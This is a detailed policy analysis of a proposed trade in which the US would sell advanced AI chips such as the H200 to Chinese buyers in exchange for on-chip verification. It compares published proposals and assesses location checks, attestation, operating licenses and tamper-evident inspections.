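# Selling advanced AI chips to rivals in exchange for on-chip verification

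## What would each side give and get?

US export controls restrict the AI chips that American companies may sell to China. Under the proposed bargain, the United States would relax some of these controls for chips with on-chip verification, meaning hardware, firmware or software that gives an outside party evidence about a chip's location, integrity or use. The Chinese side would get better chips than it can otherwise buy, and in return it would accept checks it would otherwise refuse.

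In a hypothetical deal, a Chinese cloud company, which rents computing power to other firms, wants to buy 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips for a single data center whose address it has declared to the US government. The H200 is a full-strength chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. It is more powerful than the H20, a cut-down chip Nvidia made for China, but less powerful than the next generation, Blackwell.

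### Chips and compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. In training, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model does well on example data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This work is easy to split among many processors, so operators link thousands of chips in one building. With more chips, a developer can train a bigger model, finish sooner, try more experiments or serve more customers.

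Compute is the total capacity an actor can use, measured as the number of chips weighted by their performance. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Analysts divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so the order comes to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That figure somewhat understates the order's capacity for work limited by memory, because the H200 has more and faster memory.

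The cloud company would own about as much compute as OpenAI had in 2023, and a seventeenth of what OpenAI had in 2025. That would be a serious facility, though well short of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, when it was split about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. A laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

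Few companies can fill such an order. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google shipped 976,000, and Huawei, China's leading designer, shipped 132,000. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips inside their own clouds, so a Chinese buyer can choose from Nvidia, domestic makers and, to a lesser degree, AMD. Feith, who argues for restriction, writes in *AI American Dream* that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The H200 is not one of those leading chips, but Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that it still has better software, better networking across large clusters and more performance per watt than Huawei's Ascend line. They add that the gap is smaller where Chinese engineers have closely tuned the whole system.

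Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), compared with about 20 million worldwide.

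### What an export license controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It controls AI chips mainly through performance thresholds, including one for total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, qualifies for case-by-case review. Officials start from a presumption of denial for stronger chips, including Blackwell.

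Under BIS's *Part 750*, an export license covers only the items, use and parties in the application. It caps quantity and dollar value and usually lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, and order goods already in transit to be returned or unloaded at the next port.

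That power is strongest before delivery. Suppose that BIS revokes the license when 40,000 of the 100,000 chips are running in the declared data center. The other 60,000 are not delivered, but the first 40,000 keep working as before, and the United States cannot switch them off. Their owner still has legal duties. For instance, it needs permission to resell the chips inside China, and BIS's default is to refuse. If the owner ignores those duties, the United States can punish whoever is within its reach and refuse future sales.

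A BIS rule of November 2026 takes legal control over chips already abroad about as far as it can go. It covers data centers outside China that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Under the rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner changes how they are used, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule puts a duty on the owner but does not change the chip. An expiring operating license, which is different from an export license, would require changing the chip so that it needed a new signed permission from time to time and slowed down or stopped without one.

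Officials also cannot easily find out whether anyone is breaking the rules. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the US government restricted everyone in the same way because exporters and officials could not reliably learn who held a chip after export or how they used it. Nvidia has since developed software that can indicate the country where some of its chips are running. According to Tang and Tran, it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which China is not allowed to buy, so the chips China is allowed to buy lack the feature.

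### The exchange

Each side of the bargain consists of two parties whose interests only partly overlap. On the selling side, the US government decides whether to allow the sale, and Nvidia supplies the chips. On the buying side, the cloud company wants the chips, and Beijing decides whether they may enter the country.

Nvidia gains revenue, and Washington can take a share of it. In announcing its January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) also quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The hope is that Chinese developers who build on American chips will keep needing them. Verification would also give Washington regular information about a part of China's compute, which neither a ban nor an ordinary sale provides.

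But the seller risks strengthening a military and commercial rival with chips that nobody can take back. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. They also doubt that the sales would make China dependent on American chips, since the sales did not seem to slow its drive to build its own. In their view, China could use H200s until its own factories catch up.

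The cloud company gets capacity now, from a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20. But it has to rely on a supplier whose government can cut off the next delivery, and accept a monitoring system that might expose its customers' work. Beijing worries about that exposure across the whole country, and about Huawei and other domestic chipmakers losing orders. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, at a ratio of 70 to 30. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale import, and Nvidia had stopped shipping, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

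In that episode, Beijing turned down most of an offer that included no on-chip checks. If it remains reluctant, it would see the same chip with checks added as a worse offer, and Washington would probably have to improve the terms, such as by selling a more powerful chip or a larger quantity.

Without a deal, the cloud company has three other sources of compute, none of them easy at this size. It can buy from Huawei, whose output is small, turn to smugglers, or rent chips in other countries. Many Chinese firms rented chips abroad in the mid-2020s, when, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it appeared to be lawful. The November rule now requires a license where a data center provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The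 order for 100,000 chips is more than 130 times that size.

In the short run, selling a Chinese company 100,000 chips adds close to 100,000 to China's total supply, even if the company could have obtained the equivalent of 60,000 from these substitutes. The company itself gains only 40,000, but in a shortage the Huawei chips it no longer needs go to other Chinese firms. Over a longer period, China's net gain could be smaller if foreign competition takes orders and investment away from Chinese chipmakers, though Beijing's import policy seems designed to prevent that.

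Without a deal, the United States keeps a fairly comfortable lead in compute but gives up the revenue from selling China advanced chips. It also learns little about the chips China makes, rents or smuggles in.

### What the seller could ask for

A seller who relaxes a restriction can ask for money, limits on the number or quality of the chips, written promises, or ongoing technical evidence. The H200 policy of 2026 includes the first three.

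The US government would collect its share through a 25% tariff, due when the chips enter the United States for laboratory testing on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the order would be worth $3 billion and the tariff would raise $750 million. The tariff raises the buyer's costs and gives the government a financial interest in further sales, but it has no effect on what the buyer does with the chips afterward.

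Limits on what can be exported are sturdier because they need no cooperation from the buyer once the chips have arrived. The buyer cannot turn an H200 into a Blackwell. Besides setting performance thresholds, BIS caps exports of a given product to China at half of what US customers have received, measured by total processing performance, so Nvidia could fill the order only after shipping at least 200,000 H200s to US customers. An independent laboratory confirms the specifications of each shipment, though it is allowed to test a sample rather than every chip. These limits do not affect who uses the chips or for what.

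For the imaginary order, Nvidia would have to certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and list the Chinese customers who will rent them remotely. It would also have to describe the data center's physical security and the buyer's procedures for identifying its clients, and verify that the buyer will not share the weights of models trained there with anyone outside the application without permission from BIS. BIS reserves the right to confirm these statements by any method it chooses. Tang and Tran doubt that it can confirm much inside China, where chips can move after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and the state deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work.

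A seller could also ask for continuing technical evidence, which means the chips would keep producing signed reports after delivery. The reports could show, for example, that the chips are near the declared site and running approved firmware or, in the most ambitious designs, what kind of work they are doing. The 2026 rule doesn't require this. Its laboratory test is technical, but it takes place once, before the chip leaves the United States. Only the request for continuing evidence turns a conditional sale into an exchange of chips for on-chip verification, and a seller could combine it with any of the other requests.

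### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

Arguments for on-chip verification often treat two forms of diversion as a single problem. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user, or putting it to a use, that its export license does not allow.

Smuggling involves chips that were never meant to reach China, and it typically begins with a lawful shipment to a buyer in another country. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then sent them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling comes to light; the publicly alleged cases add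 up to nearly 300,000. Even a rough location check could show whether a chip that belongs in Malaysia is now in China.

For the 100,000 licensed chips, the same check would only confirm that they are in China, which is already known. A more precise check would help somewhat. Early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran, which is enough to detect a move from Inner Mongolia to Shenzhen but not a move across town to a military laboratory. The open question for these chips is how they are used, which is much harder to establish than where they are. Customers of a cloud company log in remotely, so all 100,000 chips could stay at the declared address, pass every location test, and spend the year training a model for the Chinese armed forces.

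The two problems affect each other. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, although it is unclear whether that lasted. Licensed H200s might draw some buyers away from smugglers in the same way. They would do less to reduce demand for smuggled Blackwell chips, which were the most sought-after product on the black market in 2025 and for which no license was available.

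The difference also determines whose consent Washington needs. It can make location checks a condition of selling chips to Malaysian buyers without China's consent. Checks on how a Chinese company uses chips in its own data center require the consent of both the company and Beijing, and the United States would have to offer better chips to get it.

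## Who has proposed such a trade, and on what terms?

Most published proposals leave out at least one part of the trade: selling to a rival, loosening a restriction, or getting continuing evidence from the chips. CNAS came closest in January 2024, when it listed easier licensing for some Chinese customers as one of several possible rewards for American chip companies. Some other authors would sell verified chips only to friendlier countries, and others would sell to China without on-chip checks.

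### Rewards for exporters

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip designers better access to foreign markets if they built a specified set of security features into their controlled products. CNAS called these promises "advance export market commitments", after the contracts in which governments guarantee a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. Chip companies have little commercial reason to build features that mainly help officials enforce export controls, but the prospect of recovering lost sales would motivate them to do the research without public money.

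Commerce could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or it could replace broad controls with narrower ones aimed at particular users and uses. It could also relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, which might include the cloud company that wants 100,000 H200s if officials judged it lower-risk. But BIS dropped the presumption for the H200 in January 2026 without asking for any on-chip verification features. To make the same offer now, Washington would have to include stronger chips, such as Blackwell.

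In return, each high-performance data center chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip was running valid, current firmware and, where officials required it, had an unexpired operating license. If a check failed, the module would disable the chip. Users could also prove limited claims about their work, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without handing over sensitive data. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Officials would then grant export licenses for riskier destinations as the features survived testing, and CNAS cited exports to China as an example of a hard case. CNAS left the exact feature list to the Commerce Department, and its recommendation names no chip model or quantity for Chinese buyers.

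Tao Burga, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed a narrower version in far more detail in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. He wanted to amend the Low Processing Performance exception in the export rules, which allowed a firm in a partly restricted country to receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, with no limit for the country as a whole. Burga valued one firm's allowance at $42.5 million. A smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, use its allowance, and then set up another.

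Burga would cut the allowance to 200 chips per firm in less trusted countries, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. To collect 100,000 chips, a smuggler would then need 500 shell companies instead of 59. A firm could still receive 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS. To get a certificate for a chip model, its maker would have to show at least one of two things:

- BIS and the exporter can check regularly, for example every month, that the chip has not moved to a forbidden destination. Makers could apply on this basis 60 days after the rule's publication.
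- The chip becomes much less useful for prohibited work, especially if someone moves it to a forbidden destination. Makers could apply on this basis after ten months.

In both cases, tampering would have to be costly or leave evidence. Companies would have to report any successful circumvention they learned of, and BIS could withdraw the certificate for the whole model.

This offer is harsher than CNAS's because makers of certified chips would only keep an allowance they already had, while makers of ordinary chips would lose most of theirs. Burga chose this design so that if a security feature failed, US controls would be no weaker than before. He excludes China and Russia because he thinks a determined state might defeat the features.

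Burga cites a 2016 BIS rule as evidence that such incentives work. The rule exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise this. The example supports his claim that companies will build to a specification when market access depends on it. It is weaker evidence that on-chip checks would be secure, because encryption protects data from outsiders, while an on-chip check has to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

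The exception Burga wanted to amend was part of the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration announced in January 2025. President Trump scrapped the framework that May, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House. The framework also contained what Burga considered the best official precedent for his idea, an authorization for large data centers that depended on showing that their chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS could still apply his principle elsewhere, for example by letting foreign data centers with verified chips serve Chinese companies above the limit of about 750 H100s in its November 2026 rule.

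Some verification is being introduced without any reward. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Nvidia's chief executive was about to face questions from Congress about export controls, so fear of stricter rules may have motivated verification, as CNAS hoped market access would.

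Officials could also require verification as a condition of exports they already allow. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate location checks based on signal timing as highly effective, audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company supplies to each customer as medium, and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its line of business as low. These near-term methods are therefore better suited to catching smugglers in Malaysia than to checking what a licensed Chinese buyer does with its chips.

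### Membership in a club

Under the CNAS and Burga proposals, companies would earn market access by changing their chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states that would earn it by regulating AI. Members would commit to holding domestic frontier AI systems to common safety standards, sharing the benefits of AI with other members, and working together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

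The benefits could include subsidized access to advanced models, dedicated capacity for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. Experts from an international body would inspect or evaluate members, and members would assess one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier AI hardware and software. O'Keefe gives on-chip mechanisms a minor role, as a speculative way to prevent certain risky uses of exported chips, and relies more on governments monitoring the large companies that supply compute.

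He also warns that badly designed benefits could be destabilizing, because a state might leave the club and keep the compute and model weights it had received. Selling H200s has the same weakness. Capacity in a data center abroad would be a safer benefit, because the host could withdraw it.

O'Keefe expects America's democratic allies in Asia and Europe to form the core of the club, and he leaves open whether China could join. He adds that if China builds an independent chip industry, the club would be seriously weakened without China as a member. The club would therefore have most reason to admit China once China could make its own chips, but by then access to American chips would be a weaker incentive to join.

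*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a second club, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states found compliant with the safeguards of a new International Artificial Intelligence Agency. China could in principle comply and buy chips, but it would have to accept international safeguards as a state, which is a much larger concession than letting an outsider check one company's data center.

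### Verifiable chips in a rival's data centers

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the proposal whose technology best fits the bargain. It uses a secure processor and a protective enclosure to prove that a chip complies with agreed rules, or to enforce them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish between putting the devices on all new data center AI chips and a "targeted" deployment only on chips that cause particular concern. In the smallest targeted version, only chips going to especially untrusted buyers or countries would carry the devices, which would only verify claims about how the buyers used the chips.

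Under these terms, the Chinese cloud company could use its 100,000 chips as it liked but would have to supply proof when asked. If it refused, or if the proof revealed a violation, the seller could block further sales to the company or to its whole country, or impose sanctions. Aarne and Petrie concede that the actors most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to such pressure. A stricter version would build the penalty into the chip. The chip might work only with a regularly renewed operating license, or be unable to run large training jobs without specific authorization.

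Aarne and Petrie describe the buyers only as untrusted or potentially risky, and do not set out an offer to China. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), suggests why China might come late in the process. In its scenario, governments would first require the technology in countries under partial US restrictions, where it could open new markets for American companies. Wider use would come later, if the major powers decided to regulate AI together, perhaps after a serious incident. They would then want evidence about one another's data centers, and an international body would oversee the design and manufacture of the devices.

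Those who have set specific terms for selling advanced chips to China have relied on safeguards other than on-chip verification. The US government's conditions for selling H200s to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, included customer checks and a laboratory test in the United States, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would sell only chips no better than those China already makes in volume, and would cap the quantity to preserve America's lead in total compute. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, had proposed similar limits on both. Phillips-Robins and Tan would probably reject the order for 100,000 H200s, since by their figures the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which they call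 China's best chip.

In an article for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose renting chips to China instead of selling them. They argue that sales shrink America's lead for little benefit. Renting would also remove much of the need for on-chip verification, because the data center's owner could cut off the customer's access directly.

### Export-control relief as a concession

The United States could also offer looser chip controls as one concession in a broader agreement on AI. In return, China might promise to limit dangerous AI development anywhere in the country, including on chips it made itself, so the United States would get more than information about the chips it sold.

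*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation used to train AI models, track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. Each power would accept limits on training mainly in return for the other accepting the same limits, so China would not be accepting checks simply to buy better chips.

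At their 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI governance but did not discuss chip controls, according to *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) from MLex, a regulatory news service. MLex attributed this partly to relief from the controls becoming less urgent for Beijing as China pursued self-sufficiency.

Chatham House gives reasons to think that easing chip controls would be a weak concession. Some chips are smuggled past the controls, and developers can improve their models through better algorithms as well as more computing power. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It adds that countries also compete over how quickly they put AI to use, which often requires only smaller models. The article is mainly about whether controls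 can hold China back, but its argument implies that China has less reason to accept intrusive inspections in exchange for American chips if it can make progress without them.

The argument shows that the concession may lose value, but not that its value is already low. Chatham House itself accepts that controls appear to limit the compute available to Chinese companies. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, which suggests that the companies still wanted American chips badly, though Beijing's reluctance to let H200s into the country is better evidence for Chatham House's view. If the concession is losing value, Washington has a reason to negotiate soon.

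After Trump approved H200 exports in December 2025, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that the decision would strengthen China's military and endanger future US export controls. Supporters of a chips-for-verification deal could share part of that concern. Once Washington lifts a restriction for a share of revenue, it can no longer offer to lift that restriction in exchange for verification unless it first reimposes it.

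### The proposals compared

Six proposals would give buyers access to chips, counting the two plans to preserve America's compute lead as one. Only CNAS's includes every part of the full trade with a rival, as one option in a list. Of the other five, Burga's rules out China, O'Keefe's leaves membership undecided, and the Secure Chips Agreement depends on a state's compliance with international safeguards. The FlexHEG proposal has no named buyer, and Phillips-Robins and Tan's does not use on-chip evidence.

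| Proposal | Buyer | Chips | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Customers in restricted markets, possibly including lower-risk ones in China | Controlled data center chips with a security module | Valid firmware and license; claims about use | The chip stops working |
| Burga | Firms in less trusted countries, excluding China and Russia | Up to 1,700 certified H100-equivalents a year | Regular location checks, reduced performance when misused, or both | BIS withdraws the model's certificate |
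| O'Keefe | Member states; China's admission undecided | Frontier AI hardware | Inspections, peer review and intelligence | Expulsion and loss of access |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that comply with international safeguards | State-of-the-art chips in large quantities | A finding that the state complies | No large exports |
| FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie | Untrusted buyers or countries | AI chips with FlexHEG devices | Verified claims about location and use | Blocked sales or sanctions; in stricter versions, disabled chips |
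| Phillips-Robins and Tan | China | Chips no better than China's own, in limited numbers | Estimates of each country's total compute | Limits apply before sale |

Most of these penalties, such as revoking an export license, affect only future purchases. CNAS's operating license and the stricter forms of FlexHEG could also affect chips already in use, but the Chinese cloud company would then need an outside party's permission to keep its data center running.

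## What can an AI chip prove about its location and use?

An AI chip can give good evidence of its identity and rough evidence of its location. So far it can give very little evidence of how its owner uses it, which is what a seller to China would most want to know.

### Location from signal timing

To check where a chip is, a verifier sets up landmark servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The signature shows that the reply was signed with that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

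Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. In general:

distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip add delay. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the result is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

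Suppose a chip is licensed for a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules Shenzhen out. Even if smugglers built a microwave link, which would carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond reply could come from at most 1,500 km away.

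A slow reply is weaker evidence, because an honest chip on a congested network can look like a smuggled one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that smugglers could also obscure a chip's position by sending traffic along a roundabout route, or make it seem to be somewhere else by using private high-speed cables. The cable method should work only if the verifier compares replies with ordinary internet speeds instead of the physical limit. A smuggler who took over a landmark could falsify the reply times.

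Someone with physical access to the chip might also extract its key and leave a small computer in Johor to answer the challenges while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

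Timing also cannot locate chips in a shipping crate or a warehouse, because a chip must be powered on and connected to reply. The verifier needs a register of the chips that should reply, so that a missing reply prompts an investigation.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive alternative in which neighboring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This shows that the machines are still together but not where they are, so it would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole group.

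Timing checks are cheap. The chips already have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual landmark cost is about 0.4% of the assumed $3 billion price of the order for 100,000 H200s.

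The method is less useful for that order. If the Chinese cloud company's data center were in Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, a landmark in Ulaanbaatar would be nearly 900 km away, and even a reply with no extra delay would show only that the chips were within that distance of the landmark. Landmarks in other neighboring countries would narrow the area, but pinning the chips to one city would probably require trusted servers inside China. Even knowing the exact address would not show how the chips were being used.

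### Identity and firmware

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, configuration or workload. In the basic version, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, its hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip signs this fingerprint together with a random number from the verifier, and the verifier compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware versions.

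Basic attestation lets anyone who trusts the manufacturer's certificates conclude that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. This matters because altered firmware could falsify every other report from the chip. But a chip can run a chatbot or a weapons simulation on the same approved firmware, so basic attestation doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

Current Nvidia chips can provide cryptographic attestation, but the company's monitoring tool does not offer it for the H200. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but provides attestation only for the latter two. The H200's hardware could probably support it too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have already built a rudimentary timing check for the H100, which is also a Hopper chip, and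 that check depends on signed replies.

### Chips that enforce rules

Location checks and attestation only produce reports. If a report shows a violation, people decide how to respond, for example by stopping the next shipment. Other proposed features would make the chip itself enforce a rule by slowing down, stopping or refusing a connection.

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A location check needs secure firmware, because a flaw in the firmware would expose information or produce a false report. A flaw in a shutdown mechanism could let an attacker switch off a data center.

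An expiring operating license is the simplest kind of enforcement. The license issuer signs a message that allows a particular chip to run for a limited time or a limited amount of computation, and the chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. With 90-day licenses, the 40,000 H200s delivered in the earlier example would stop within 90 days of the last renewal. The issuer would not learn from the licenses what the chips had been doing until then.

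*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie, one of the researchers behind FlexHEG, that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks the license and controls some essential circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective barrier surrounds them all. Ansari rates on-chip metering of this kind as needing research and development.

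Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect.

A chip could also limit how many others it connects to. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, while a finished model can serve users on much smaller groups. If the hardware allowed groups of at most 256, the cloud company's 100,000 H200s would form about 390 separate groups. These could still serve many customers but would be poorly suited to one enormous training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such a feature could verify how an operator has configured a cluster and, where regulation authorized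 it, enforce a limit.

The limit would not stop harmful work that fits on 256 chips. It would also become less effective as developers learn to train models across loosely connected groups of chips. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to any control based on compute.

### Evidence about the work

The most readily available evidence about use comes from the cloud company's own records. Its billing and allocation logs show which customer had how many chips and for how long, and Avellar and Grunewald explain how an auditor could turn them into an amount of computation:

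computation = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

An H200 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. A customer who used 10,000 of them for 30 days at 40% utilization would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, so the auditor would have good reason to ask what the customer was training. But the auditor couldn't tell from the count whether it was a commercial chatbot or a military model. Avellar and Grunewald also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need relatively little compute.

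Software can also guess what kind of work a chip is doing from side effects such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, a data center running 10,000 jobs a month would get about 500 wrong labels. Researchers tested the classifiers in cooperative settings, but not systematically against operators who disguise their work. Telling civilian training from military training is also much harder than telling training from other computing.

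Counters inside the chip would be harder to falsify than the operator's logs if the operator could not alter the counters. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest method of on-chip metering but the weakest against a hostile owner.

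### FlexHEG's processor and enclosure

FlexHEG tries to solve that problem by sealing the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which monitors all the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. The processor could add up the computation in a training run without counting any of it twice, then sign a statement that the run stayed below an agreed size. The verifier would not need to see the data or the model.

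The same processor could enforce the limit by refusing further instructions. It could also check other agreed rules that can be expressed in terms of what passes through the chip. A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per run is easy to express this way, but a ban on military use is not, because the purpose of a calculation often depends on who receives the result.

Both the verifier and the buyer have to trust the guarantee processor, which raises the separate problem of finding designs that both countries could trust. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG researchers recommend open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the processor. Putting everything in one processor makes the system easier to protect, but a single successful attack could then defeat all of it. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip down.

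Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, the same range CNAS gave for its own security features, and another four years to reach enough chips. Counting from Ansari's paper of April 2026, metering would reach enough chips between late 2031 and 2034. A seller who wanted FlexHEG evidence from the order for 100,000 chips would have to postpone the sale by years or accept weaker evidence at first.

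### Seals and inspectors

An enclosure could be tamper-proof, so that nobody can break in, or tamper-evident, so that breaking in leaves lasting traces. Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors. A state with a good laboratory and thousands of chips to practice on might eventually open almost anything, but doing so without leaving a mark would be harder.

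Tamper-evident chips need occasional physical inspections, because the marks left by tampering help only if someone looks for them. An intruder who has copied a chip's key can keep sending correctly signed reports, and a remote verifier cannot distinguish these from honest ones.

The inspectors can examine a sample. If the owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the cloud company had altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. With only 100 altered chips, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch tampering on the scale needed for a large secret training run but likely to miss a handful of altered chips in a laboratory. These odds hold only if the inspectors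 can recognize an altered chip and the company can't choose which chips they see.

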